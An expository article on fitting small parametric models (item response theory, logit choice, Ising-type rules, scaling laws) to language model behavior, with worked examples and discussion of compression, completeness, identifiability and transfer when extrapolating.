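# Simple parametric models of language model behavior and when they extrapolate

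## What it means to fit a small model to a language model's behavior

A parametric model of language model behavior is a formula that predicts how a language model will respond to an input. The formula has a small, fixed number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which researchers estimate from the language model's recorded responses. The language model itself is a program with billions of parameters, trained on huge amounts of text, that continues whatever passage it receives. The formula leaves out nearly all of this detail and describes the language model with a few quantities, such as an ability score on a test, a sensitivity to price or a tendency to follow peers.

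Most of these formulas are much older than language models. Ernst Ising published his model of magnetism in 1925, Georg Rasch his model of test answers in 1960, and Daniel McFadden his model of consumer choice in 1974. Researchers have since applied all three to language models with few changes. "Model" can therefore mean either the language model under study or the behavioral model, which is the formula that describes it.

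### Behavior as a probability distribution

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt (the text that a user or a program sends in). At each step, the system computes a probability for every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model's behavior is the mapping from each prompt to the probabilities of all possible answers, and a single answer is one draw from them. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, define behavior this way, as a rule that assigns to every description of a decision problem a probability distribution over the available actions. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) similarly treats the prompt as a designed input and the distribution over responses as the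 observable output, leaving out the system's training and internal workings.

For a yes-or-no question, one number describes the distribution, such as a 0.8 probability of yes. Open-ended requests have too many possible answers to list, so researchers first sort the answers into categories. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) label each output by whether it shows a given behavior, such as giving usable instructions for making chlorine gas. They study the probability that a sampled response to a fixed prompt shows that behavior.

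The simplest way to measure such a probability is to count how often the behavior occurs, but this takes many samples. With 100 samples, an estimate near one half has a standard error of five percentage points, and a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 outputs will probably not appear. Some systems expose their probabilities directly. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) rescales the probabilities of the options in a multiple-choice question so that they sum to one, then uses the correct option's share as the response, which gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of only right or wrong.

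Other experiments remove the randomness. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tests how language models choose hotels, with the temperature (which controls random choice) set to zero so that the model always takes the most probable token. The probabilities in the fitted formula then describe instead how often the choice goes one way across many hotel pairs that look alike on the measured features, and the "noise" stands for whatever those features leave out.

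A behavioral model replaces the full prompt with a few measured features and predicts the distribution from them. In a loan application, an example from Dong and colleagues, the features might be income, credit history and debt-to-income ratio. The language model's prompt also includes the applicant's life story and the tone of the letter. A formula that omits these will predict well only if they have little effect or their effects average out.

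### The logistic function

Suppose the only features are the ability of the language model and the difficulty of the question. A straight-line formula for the probability of a right answer would soon run below 0 or above 1. Statisticians therefore apply the straight line to the logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), which can take any value. The logistic function, written σ, turns the logit back into a probability:

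σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In Rasch's model, the logit is ability minus difficulty. With ability 2 and difficulty 1, the logit is 2 − 1 = 1, so the odds are e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, and the probability is 2.72/3.72, or about 0.73. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies this model to language models that mark students' answers.

Equal ability and difficulty give a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.50. Logits of 2, 3 and 4 give probabilities of 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98. Each added unit multiplies the odds by 2.72, but the first unit above zero raises the probability by 23 percentage points and the fourth by only 3. A large gain in ability can therefore barely change the probability of a correct answer on easy questions. Only the difference between ability and difficulty enters the formula, so values of 102 and 101 give the same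 probability as 2 and 1, and researchers have to fix the zero point by convention. This is a simple case of the broader problem of identifiability, which is whether the data can single out one set of parameter values.

### Fitting and testing

The standard way to estimate the parameters is maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed responses most probable. Suppose a language model answers three questions of known difficulty 0, 1 and 2, and gets the first two right and the third wrong. If its ability were 1, these outcomes would have probabilities of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.73, and their product, the likelihood, would be 0.27. The likelihood is 0.32 at ability 2 and 0.23 at ability 3. It peaks near 1.8, where the formula gives an expected score of two right answers out of three.

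Usually the difficulties are also unknown, and the computer estimates them together with the abilities. With N language models and M questions, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) estimates N + 2M numbers, with an ability for each language model and a difficulty and a discrimination for each question. Discrimination is how sharply a question separates weak systems from strong ones. If a language model answers every question correctly, the likelihood keeps rising as its ability goes to infinity, so there is no finite estimate. The usual fix is to add a prior, a mild assumption about which values are plausible. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), for example, assumes that abilities follow a bell curve around zero. Machine-learning papers often describe fitting as minimizing cross-entropy, which for yes-or-no responses is the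 same as maximizing likelihood.

A close match to the data used for fitting is weak evidence that a model will predict new data, because the fitting procedure chose the parameters to produce that match. Researchers therefore hold out some observations and test the model's predictions on those. The choice of observations determines what the test can show. If a dataset has 50 questions, each in ten wordings, and the researcher holds out a random tenth of the answers, the data used for fitting will almost always include the same questions in other wordings. Holding out all the answers to one wording is a harder test, and it is the relevant one for predicting responses to a new wording. Dong and colleagues do this and, as a benchmark, also fit the same formula directly to data from the held-out wording. The difference in error between the two fits separates the failure to transfer from the errors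 the formula would make anyway.

A held-out score should also be compared with that of a simple baseline. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) predicts the opinions of language model agents that exchange messages over several rounds. Agents rarely change their opinions between rounds, so a rule that repeats the last opinion would look accurate. The researchers use that rule as a baseline and weight changed and unchanged opinions equally in the score.

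### The shared form

Four of the main families of behavioral model put a simple expression for the logit into the same logistic function.

| Family | Event | Logit of the event | Estimated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item response theory | right answer | discrimination × (ability − difficulty) | all three |
| Logit choice | option A over option B | weights × (attributes of A − attributes of B) + order effect | one weight per attribute, order effect |
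| Ising response rule | agent takes side +1 | coupling × (sum of neighbors' positions) + field | coupling, field |
| Time horizon | agent completes the task | slope × (log horizon − log human time) | horizon, slope |

Rasch's model is the model in the first row with discrimination set to the same value for every question. The model in the last row is similar. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation group METR, uses measured human working time instead of estimated difficulty. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is one half. If the horizon is one hour and the slope is 1 per doubling of task length, the formula predicts success with probability 0.73 on a half-hour task and 0.27 on a two-hour task.

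The formula in the choice row assumes that each option has a utility, a number for how strongly the chooser favors it, plus random noise. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, fit one such formula per language model to choices between hotel rooms. If each extra dollar lowers the logit by 0.02, a room that costs $50 more than an otherwise identical one has a logit of −1 and is chosen 27% of the time. If breakfast raises the logit by 1, it exactly offsets the $50. Dividing the breakfast weight by the size of the price weight (1 / 0.02) gives the willingness to pay for breakfast, $50.

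The Ising rule predicts an agent's choice from its neighbors' choices instead of from attributes. Each neighbor counts as +1 or −1, depending on which side it takes. If three neighbors are on one side and one is on the other, the sum is 2, and multiplying it by a coupling of 0.5 gives a logit of 1. The agent's own leaning, called the field, is then added, so a field of −1 would bring the logit to 0 and make the agent equally likely to choose either side. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates the coupling and the field from logs of agents' successive answers. In the mean-field version, each agent responds to the average opinion of the whole group, so the network of connections no longer matters.

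Parts of this resemblance are exact. Holehouse and Pollitt (2021), in *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions*, use a switching rule that describes both magnetic particles flipping in physics and people imitating each other in economics, with the agents' rationality in place of inverse temperature. Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, prove that the Ising model gives the same probabilities for a set of answers as one version of item response theory with several abilities. The two models still explain differently why answers are correlated. Item response theory attributes the correlation to a common cause, the ability, while in the network view, which *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) presents alongside it, the answers affect one another.

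### Scaling laws

Scaling laws have another form, because they predict an amount of error and not the odds of an action. The error is usually the loss, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the next token in text that developers kept out of its training. A common version, in the notation of *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of the field, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of the language model's internal parameters and D the number of tokens in its training data. The five fitted numbers are E, A, B, α and β. E is a floor that no amount of size or data removes, and the other two terms are power laws. With α = 0.3, a tenfold increase in N halves the size term. If the floor is 1.7, the size term starts at 0.4 and data is plentiful enough to ignore, two tenfold increases take the loss from 2.1 to 1.9 and then to 1.8. Once the floor is subtracted, a single power law is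 a straight line on logarithmic axes. An error in the floor bends that line and distorts the exponent, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns.

The data also differ, because each observation is a complete training run. A dataset often has only a few dozen runs, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026). Fitting minimizes either the squared differences between predicted and observed losses or, more commonly, the differences between their logarithms, using a penalty that limits the influence of outlying runs.

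### Uses, and directions of extrapolation

Such formulas can make testing cheaper. If a fit shows that a few questions separate systems much better than the rest, testers can ask only those. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which counts a safe response as a right answer, selects prompts by how well they separate systems (their discrimination). Formulas can also help compare systems from different years. Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) become too easy within a few years, and Kwa and colleagues wanted a scale that could cover both GPT-2, from 2019, and systems from 2025. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, similarly looks for a unit that carries over between generations, namely the number of simultaneous rules a language model can follow at a stated success rate.

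Developers also use these fits to forecast. For example, scaling laws help them decide how to design a language model and how much computing power to train it with, long before the expensive training run begins. In safety work, the aim is to foresee dangers. Many developers have promised to choose safeguards based on measured capabilities, but Jones and colleagues point out that test sets contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while released systems process billions of requests a day.

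Most of these uses extrapolate a formula beyond the data it was fitted to. The formula can predict accurately in one direction and fail in another, so anyone who says that a fit generalizes has to say in which direction.

- New questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate what each question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge, and predict success on questions that the language model has not yet faced. An average score cannot do this, since it is the same for the easiest problem in the set and the hardest.
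- Stronger systems. Kwa and colleagues draw a line through the time horizons of systems released from 2019 to 2025 and extend it to systems that nobody has built.
- Larger scale. A developer fits a scaling law to small training runs and reads off the loss of a run with, say, 300 times the computing power of the largest, the distance that Mlodozeniec and Frei examine.
- Other wording. In the ultimatum game one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Dong and colleagues note that the proposer may be "Player A" in one prompt and "Employee 47" in the next, with the same money at stake.
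- Other tasks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimates utilities from choices between pairs of outcomes. The language model then produces work for a competition whose sponsor will fund one of those outcomes if the entry wins, and the question is whether a favored outcome leads to better work.
- Larger or differently connected groups. El and colleagues fit their rule to groups of 32 agents with random connections and apply it to agents on a square grid. A user of the rule might equally want to know about a group of several hundred.
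- Rarer events. From 1,000 test prompts, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000.
- Real use after release. A travel company might measure an agent's price sensitivity on constructed pairs of hotels, as Kireyev does, and then predict what the agent will book for customers. This step usually combines several of the others, because customers choose their own words, add requests that the test never included and send far more of them.

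## When a good fit explains something

Suppose a formula with a few weights closely matches a language model's choices between hotel rooms, as in the work of Reusens and colleagues. A researcher might conclude from this that the weights summarize the recorded choices, that they predict further choices, that the language model is generally sensitive to price, or that price drives its choices. Each of these claims needs evidence beyond the match.

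| Claim about the fit | In the hotel example | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It compresses the data | A few weights stand in for thousands of choices | The description stays shorter after a charge for the formula's flexibility |
| It predicts new data of the same kind | The weights predict choices between new pairs built in the same way | Accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with a baseline and with the best achievable accuracy |
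| It names a stable property | The language model is just as sensitive to price when it books flights | Weights from hotels predict choices elsewhere without refitting |
| It describes a cause | A higher price makes the language model reject a room | A change in price alone shifts the choices by the predicted amount |

### Compression

Writing down 1,000 yes-or-no answers takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a formula predicts each answer with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. A code that uses shorter strings for likelier answers then needs only about 469 bits, plus an allowance for the formula itself. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, bases the allowance on the formula's flexibility:

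description length = −log(probability of the data under the best-fitting parameters) + complexity

A formula's complexity is the logarithm of the sum, over every data set that could have occurred, of the highest probability the formula can give that data set under any parameter values. A formula that can fit almost anything has a high complexity.

More common criteria, such as AIC and BIC, penalize a model for its number of parameters, which can mislead. Cueva simulated valuations of 50 lotteries under two theories of risky choice. Both theories have two parameters, but their complexities were 1.88 and 5.12. When the data came from the less flexible theory, AIC and BIC picked it only 48% of the time, no better than chance, while description length picked it 99% of the time.

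A theory can also beat chance and still fail to compress the data. Cueva reanalyzed the strategies of 96 people in a prisoner's dilemma with eight possible strategies. One theory of moral preferences allows three of the eight, and 55% of the people chose one of those three. But a code based on the theory was about 7% longer than a plain list of the choices. Adding logistic noise, which makes some departures from the theory more likely than others, made the code about 10% shorter than the list.

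### Prediction and completeness

Held-out error is hard to judge by itself, because some of the variation in behavior is unpredictable from the measured features. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore ask how much of the predictable variation a theory captures. They call this share its completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

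The baseline is a naive rule. Researchers can estimate the best achievable error with a lookup table that predicts the average answer to each question, if they have many answers to each.

*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) applies the measure to an experiment in which people stated the sure amount they would accept in place of a lottery. The baseline, which predicts that people will state the lottery's average payout, had a mean squared error of 98.32. A three-parameter version of prospect theory, in which people value money nonlinearly and misjudge probabilities, had an error of 63.75, and the lookup table had an error of 61.87. Prospect theory reduced the error by 34.57 out of a possible 36.45, a completeness of 95%. Its error was still about two thirds of the baseline's, mostly because people valued the same lottery differently.

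Liang (2025) points out in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that when a model's completeness is low, a better formula with the same features could improve its predictions. If completeness is already near 100%, only new features can improve them. For a language model, a new feature might be the wording of the prompt.

Completeness depends heavily on the baseline. Expected utility, with one parameter for the curvature of the value of money, is 18% complete in Fudenberg and colleagues' analysis. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) uses lotteries from the same set of experiments but takes the midpoint between the two prizes as the baseline. Against this much weaker baseline, expected utility is 62% complete.

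### Restrictiveness

A completeness of 95% means little if the formula would score as well on almost any data. To check, Fudenberg and colleagues generate random hypothetical data sets and fit the formula to each. They divide the formula's error by the baseline's error on each data set, and the average of these ratios is the formula's restrictiveness. A value of 0 means the formula can fit every data set, and a value of 1 means it never improves on the baseline.

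For the lotteries, they drew 100 random sets of valuations, requiring only that each valuation lie between the two prizes and that nobody value a plainly better lottery less. Prospect theory had a restrictiveness of 0.29, so it was on average 71% complete on the random data. It was 95% complete on real data, but much of that success comes from its flexibility. The restrictiveness estimate is uncertain, since small changes in how they drew the random data moved it between 0.17 and 0.41.

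| Version of prospect theory | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of value, two parameters for probability | 95% | 0.29 |
| Two parameters for probability only | 91% | 0.49 |
| Curvature of value, one parameter for probability | 84% | 0.43 |
| Curvature of value only (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |

Leaving out the curvature of value lowers completeness by four points but makes the formula far more restrictive. The two-parameter version that keeps curvature is less complete and less restrictive than the two-parameter version that drops it.

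Restrictiveness also depends on the questions asked. On lotteries with three outcomes, the restrictiveness of prospect theory rises to 0.50, so a good fit there would be better evidence for the theory. Fudenberg and colleagues also studied formulas for predicting people's first moves in 466 simple games. One formula assumes that players expect their opponent to choose at random and puts the resulting payoffs into a logistic rule. It fitted real play better than a well-known rival and also ruled out more hypothetical play.

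### Identifiability

Even a formula that passes these tests can leave its parameters undetermined. Suppose an agent chooses a 50% chance of 500 over a sure 100 with probability 0.6, and the model is

logit = β(0.5·500^r − 100^r)

Here r sets how fast the value of extra money falls off, and β sets how sharply the agent responds to differences in value. The logit of 0.6 is 0.405. If r = 1, the bracket equals 150, and β = 0.0027 gives the right logit. If r = 0.5, the bracket equals 1.18, and β = 0.34 fits equally well. Many other pairs of r and β would also fit.

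Multiplying both amounts by ten multiplies the logit by 10^r. The logit becomes 4.05 with r = 1, a probability of 0.98, and 1.28 with r = 0.5, a probability of 0.78. Two perfect fits therefore give predictions that differ by 20 percentage points for the larger gamble.

Repeating the original question a million times would measure the 0.6 more precisely but leave r just as uncertain. Asking a slightly different question hardly helps. If the amounts are 10% larger, the predictions are 0.610 and 0.605, and it would take tens of thousands of answers to tell them apart. If the amounts are multiplied by ten, 100 answers would probably be enough.

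One could also keep the amounts and lower the chance of winning to 30%. The two values of r then give predictions of 0.53 and 0.24, which are easy to tell apart. But any forecast for larger amounts would still assume that one value of r holds at all stakes. That assumption failed in Einsiedler's analysis of lotteries over losses, where people became more averse to risk at the largest stakes than a formula of this kind allows. The data must therefore vary widely along the dimension that the researcher wants to extrapolate. The same difficulty arises when prospect theory fitted to a language model's choices gives extreme parameter values, or when different growth curves fit the past trend in time horizons.

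Held-out tests do not reliably expose the problem. In another simulation, Cueva generated valuations from a formula with curved value and compared it with a rival that bends probabilities instead. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a formula to part of the data and tests it on the rest, picked the true formula 97% of the time when payoffs ranged from 0 to 1, but 56% of the time when they ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Curvature had so little effect within the narrow range that noise dominated the estimate of it, and the wrong formula often predicted better.

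### Transfer to new conditions

If a parameter represents a stable property, its value should also hold in conditions outside the original data. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested this with people's valuations of two-outcome lotteries, using 44 groups of subjects from 14 papers. They compared expected utility and prospect theory with two flexible machine-learning algorithms, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

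When the researchers fitted and tested the methods on the same group, both algorithms beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The gap was small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times that of the random forest. They then fitted each method to one group and predicted another. To make the errors comparable, they divided each by the lowest error that any method achieved when fitted directly to the second group. The 5th percentile of this ratio was 1.02 for both prospect theory and the random forest, but the 95th percentile was 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest, so the random forest's worst failures were much larger.

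Flexibility alone does not explain the difference. In 30 of the groups, each from a different country, people valued almost exactly the same lotteries, and the errors of all the methods covered nearly the same range. The algorithms fell behind when the lotteries changed. Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which one group values a 50% chance of 10 at 3, and the next group values a lottery that pays 20 with 10% probability and 10 otherwise at 11. Expected utility, with its parameter fitted to the first lottery, predicts 10.8 for the second, while a decision tree trained on the first lottery predicts 3.

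The gap was widest in the three groups where all the training lotteries had the same prizes. In those groups, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times in the others. As in the stakes problem, the training data couldn't show how behavior changes with the prize, but the economic formula includes an assumption about this, which was roughly right here. The evidence comes from people answering one type of question, so a small formula may not transfer as well for language models. Dong and colleagues ran a similar test of portability on language models by changing the wording of a decision.

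Einsiedler uses a stricter test, fixing the parameters before looking at the new data. With values drawn from the range in earlier studies, prospect theory had a completeness of 0.64 on lotteries over gains, compared with 0.97 after refitting. On lotteries over losses, it scored −0.29, worse than the baseline, compared with 0.98 after refitting. The formula could describe both kinds of lottery, but the published parameter values fit losses poorly, largely because of the two lotteries with the largest stakes.

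### Causes

Experimenters can fairly easily test whether a feature of the prompt causes a choice. For example, they can change the price of a room, keep every other word the same and record the answers. Claims about the process that produces the answer are harder to test. Epskamp and colleagues proved that the Ising model and one version of item response theory can give identical probabilities, so experimenters cannot tell from any number of recorded answers which model describes the process. They might be able to tell by intervening. Forcing one answer to change should shift the others if the answers affect one another, as in the Ising model, but not if they only share a common cause, as in item response theory.

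Models built from a system's own internal parts can mislead too. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to close nested brackets. They then simplified the attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant earlier brackets. With part of it reduced to four dimensions, the simplified version still made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the simplified version often went wrong, while the original remained almost perfect.

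A different simplification, which made the network attend to a single earlier bracket, matched the original on new patterns but slightly outperformed it on brackets nested more deeply than in training. A researcher would have underestimated the original by relying on the first simplification and overestimated it by relying on the second.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the first kind of simplification kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer detail that mattered only in unfamiliar cases. They found similar gaps when they tested somewhat larger networks, trained on Java code, on other programming languages, but not when they tested them on more deeply nested Java. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Still, the simplified versions kept far more of the original system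 than a three-parameter formula does.

### Whether prediction is enough

An evaluator might object that if a formula predicts what a system will do, it need not explain the behavior or describe anything real. Einsiedler cites a similar position in economics, Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that the worth of a theory lies in its predictions.

For conditions like those already tested, the objection is sound. Someone who wants to know the failure rate on the next 1,000 questions from the same source can use whatever predicts best, which was usually a flexible algorithm in Andrews and colleagues' tests within one group. But in the stakes example, r = 1 and r = 0.5 have been equally accurate so far, so an evaluator can't use past accuracy to choose between 0.98 and 0.78 for the larger gamble.

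The simplest remedy is to ask the agent about the larger gamble, which requires no theory of how the agent works. Prediction is therefore enough when the evaluator can test under the conditions of interest. Often the evaluator cannot, because the forecast concerns a system that nobody has built or a failure too rare to show up in tests. The evaluator must then assume that the formula still holds, and evidence of a stable property or a cause makes that assumption reasonable. Causes also matter to anyone who wants to change the behavior. A formula might accurately predict how often a language model follows its peers without showing a developer how to make it follow them less.

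Evaluators can also search for conditions in which a formula fails. Liang describes an experiment on a simple model of how people play games, which assumes that each player chooses the move that would be best against an opponent who moves at random. The model predicted the results of existing experiments very well. Fudenberg and Liang then trained an algorithm to recognize games in which the model was likely to fail, generated new games of that kind and had people play them. The model predicted play in these games poorly, although people's moves followed consistent patterns that another model explained better. Its earlier success probably depended partly on which games experimenters had chosen to study.

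## Ability and difficulty: item response theory

A language model's accuracy on a benchmark also depends on which questions the testers chose. If they swap half the questions for harder ones, accuracy falls even though the model has not changed. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, is meant to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the questions by estimating an ability for each model and a few parameters for each question.

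### Three formulas

The common versions differ in how many parameters each question has. With θ for ability, b for difficulty, a for discrimination and c for guessing, the probability of a right answer is

- one parameter (Rasch's model): σ(θ − b)
- two parameters: σ(a(θ − b))
- three parameters: c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Discrimination sets how quickly the chance of a correct answer rises with ability around the point where ability equals difficulty. If one language model's ability is one unit above a question's difficulty and another's is one unit below, a discrimination of 2 gives them 88% and 12% chances of answering correctly. A discrimination of 0.5 gives them 62% and 38% chances, so their answers are much weaker evidence of which model is stronger.

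The guessing parameter is the minimum probability of success on a question. It is usually near 0.25 for a question with four options, because a very weak language model will still pick the right option about a quarter of the time. With a guessing parameter of 0.25, a language model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% when the parameter is zero.

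### Estimating everything from one table

The data form a table with a row for each language model, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* estimates the abilities and the question parameters with a common procedure that alternates between them. The procedure starts from a rough guess at the question parameters and finds the abilities that fit best. It then holds those abilities fixed, finds the question parameters that fit best, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Because the formula multiplies two unknowns, discrimination and ability, the procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best overall.

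The best solution is not unique. As in Rasch's model, shifting every ability and difficulty by the same amount leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. With discriminations in the formula, so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination. The table therefore doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit, much as the same temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Researchers can set both, for example by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

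The signs are also ambiguous, because a scale on which weak systems have high abilities and every discrimination is negative fits just as well. Requiring discriminations to be zero or more rules this out. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with this constraint, all equally good solutions put the language models in the same order.

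A question that every system gets right, or every system gets wrong, has no finite difficulty estimate, just as a system with a perfect score has no finite ability estimate. Such questions are common in language model data. When Qu and colleagues analyzed six benchmarks with results for 2,211 language models, a widely used statistics program failed to converge on four of the benchmarks. Their own algorithm handled all six and ran 41 to 86 times as fast as the quickest alternative.

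### Equal accuracy, different abilities

Suppose two language models, X and Y, each answer two of four questions correctly.

| Question | Discrimination | Difficulty | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | right | right |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | wrong | wrong |

Under the two-parameter formula, the maximum-likelihood ability is the one that satisfies

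sum of a over the questions answered correctly = sum of a·p over all the questions

For Y, the left side is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. At an ability of 0.5, the formula gives success probabilities of 0.73, 0.27, 0.56 and 0.44, and the right side is also 2.5. For X, the left side is 4, and the two sides match at an ability of about 1.5. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but X comes out a full unit higher because it got both of the sharply discriminating questions right. (With only four questions, the standard errors are about 0.8 and 1.0, so nobody should bet on X.)

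The difficulty of the questions answered correctly did not affect this result. If Y had answered question 4 correctly instead of question 3, its ability would still be 0.5. When every system takes the same test, the two-parameter formula gives extra credit only for discriminating questions, although people often describe item response theory as giving extra credit for hard ones. Rasch's model gives no question extra credit, so it ranks systems that took the same test exactly as accuracy does.

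Question difficulty affects ability estimates when systems take different tests. In the earlier example, two right answers out of three gave an ability of about 1.8 under Rasch's model. On questions two units harder, the same score would give about 3.8. Difficulty also matters in the three-parameter version, which gives less weight to right answers that are likely to be guesses. If a language model's ability is three units below the difficulty of a four-option question with a discrimination of 1, a right answer has only about a sixth of its usual weight.

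### What the formulas assume

All three formulas assume that ability has one dimension, so one number per language model is enough to describe it. They also assume local independence, which means that among models of equal ability, getting one question right does not change the probability of getting another right. Without local independence, the likelihood is not simply the product of the individual answers' probabilities.

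*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* points out that a language model's answers can be dependent even though it usually answers each question in a fresh session, with no memory of the previous one. A language model will tend to get two questions that depend on the same obscure theorem both right or both wrong, whatever its general ability. The second question then adds little information, and the fit seems more precise than it is. If the correlation that remains between equally informative questions after accounting for ability averages r, then n questions provide only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.01, 100 questions are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and 1,000 to about 91.

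Contamination, the leaking of test questions into the training data, breaks the assumption more severely. A language model that has memorized part of a test will answer that part correctly however hard it is, so its estimated ability will be too high. If many of the systems in the table trained on the same leaked questions, the estimated difficulty of those questions will instead be too low.

Language models are also an unusual population of test takers. An exam board can calibrate its questions on thousands of people, but a language model benchmark may have results from only tens or hundreds of systems, and far more questions than systems. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* notes that asking the same system again reduces the noise in its answers but does not add a test taker. Many systems are trained on overlapping text or adapted from the same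 original model, and they tend to share mistakes. The usual standard errors are calculated as if the systems were independent, so they are probably too small.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected published scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks, with about 23% of the cells in the table filled. In small blocks of the table with no gaps, covering at most 42 language models and 13 benchmarks, one factor explained 78% to 90% of the variation among language models, and two factors explained more than 90%. One number is therefore a good summary of public benchmark scores. The first factor looks like general capability, since scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The variation it leaves out also follows a pattern, with the second factor separating coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search by agents.

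The approximation is worse when humans are on the same scale as AI systems, because some tasks are trivial for humans and hard for AI systems. No single order of difficulty fits both groups. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead gives each test taker four abilities.

### Shorter tests

In practice, item response theory has mainly been used to save money by asking fewer questions. An early example was *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo et al., 2024), whose method is described in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026). The method fits a formula to existing results, groups questions with similar parameters and picks a representative question from each group. A new language model answers only those questions. The method estimates the model's ability from its answers, then uses that ability to predict its success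 rate on each question it skipped. Suppose the model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the formula predicts 55% on the remaining 900. Its estimated score on the full benchmark is then (60 + 495) / 1,000, or 55.5%. A refined version, gp-IRT, averages this estimate with a second one that weights each chosen question by the size of its group.

Everyone takes the same short test under this method. Adaptive testing, long used in human exams, instead chooses each question in light of the previous answers. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied it to language models. Their method always asks the question with the highest Fisher information, which measures how much an answer would sharpen the ability estimate:

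information = a² · p · (1 − p)

A question's information is largest when its difficulty equals the language model's ability, so that p is one half. A question with a discrimination of 1 then has an information of 0.25. For a language model three units stronger, the same question has an information of only 0.045, since a right answer is nearly certain. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the language model's ability and picks the next question the same way, so stronger language models soon get harder questions.

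Hofmann and colleagues fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, fitting each benchmark separately because a joint fit worked worse. They then followed six other language models through training, testing between 61 and 94 saved versions of each. They measured validity and noise, and lower values are better for both. Validity is the error in predicting a language model's rank on one benchmark from its result on another that tests the same skill. Noise is how much the score moved up and down between successive versions, relative to its overall change.

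| | Random questions, accuracy | Random questions, ability | Adaptive questions, ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error, 10 questions | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error, 500 questions | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Noise, 10 questions | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Noise, 500 questions | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the gain in rank prediction comes from scoring by ability, and little of that gain is left at 500 questions. The reduction in noise comes from choosing questions adaptively. Without adaptive choice, item response theory can increase the noise. At 100 questions, the noise was 30.5 with tinyBenchmarks, 19.8 with random questions scored by accuracy, and 6.1 with the adaptive method. The adaptive method also avoids faulty questions, because a question with a wrong answer key usually discriminates poorly. On a benchmark where other researchers had marked the errors, a random set of 100 questions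 contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set.

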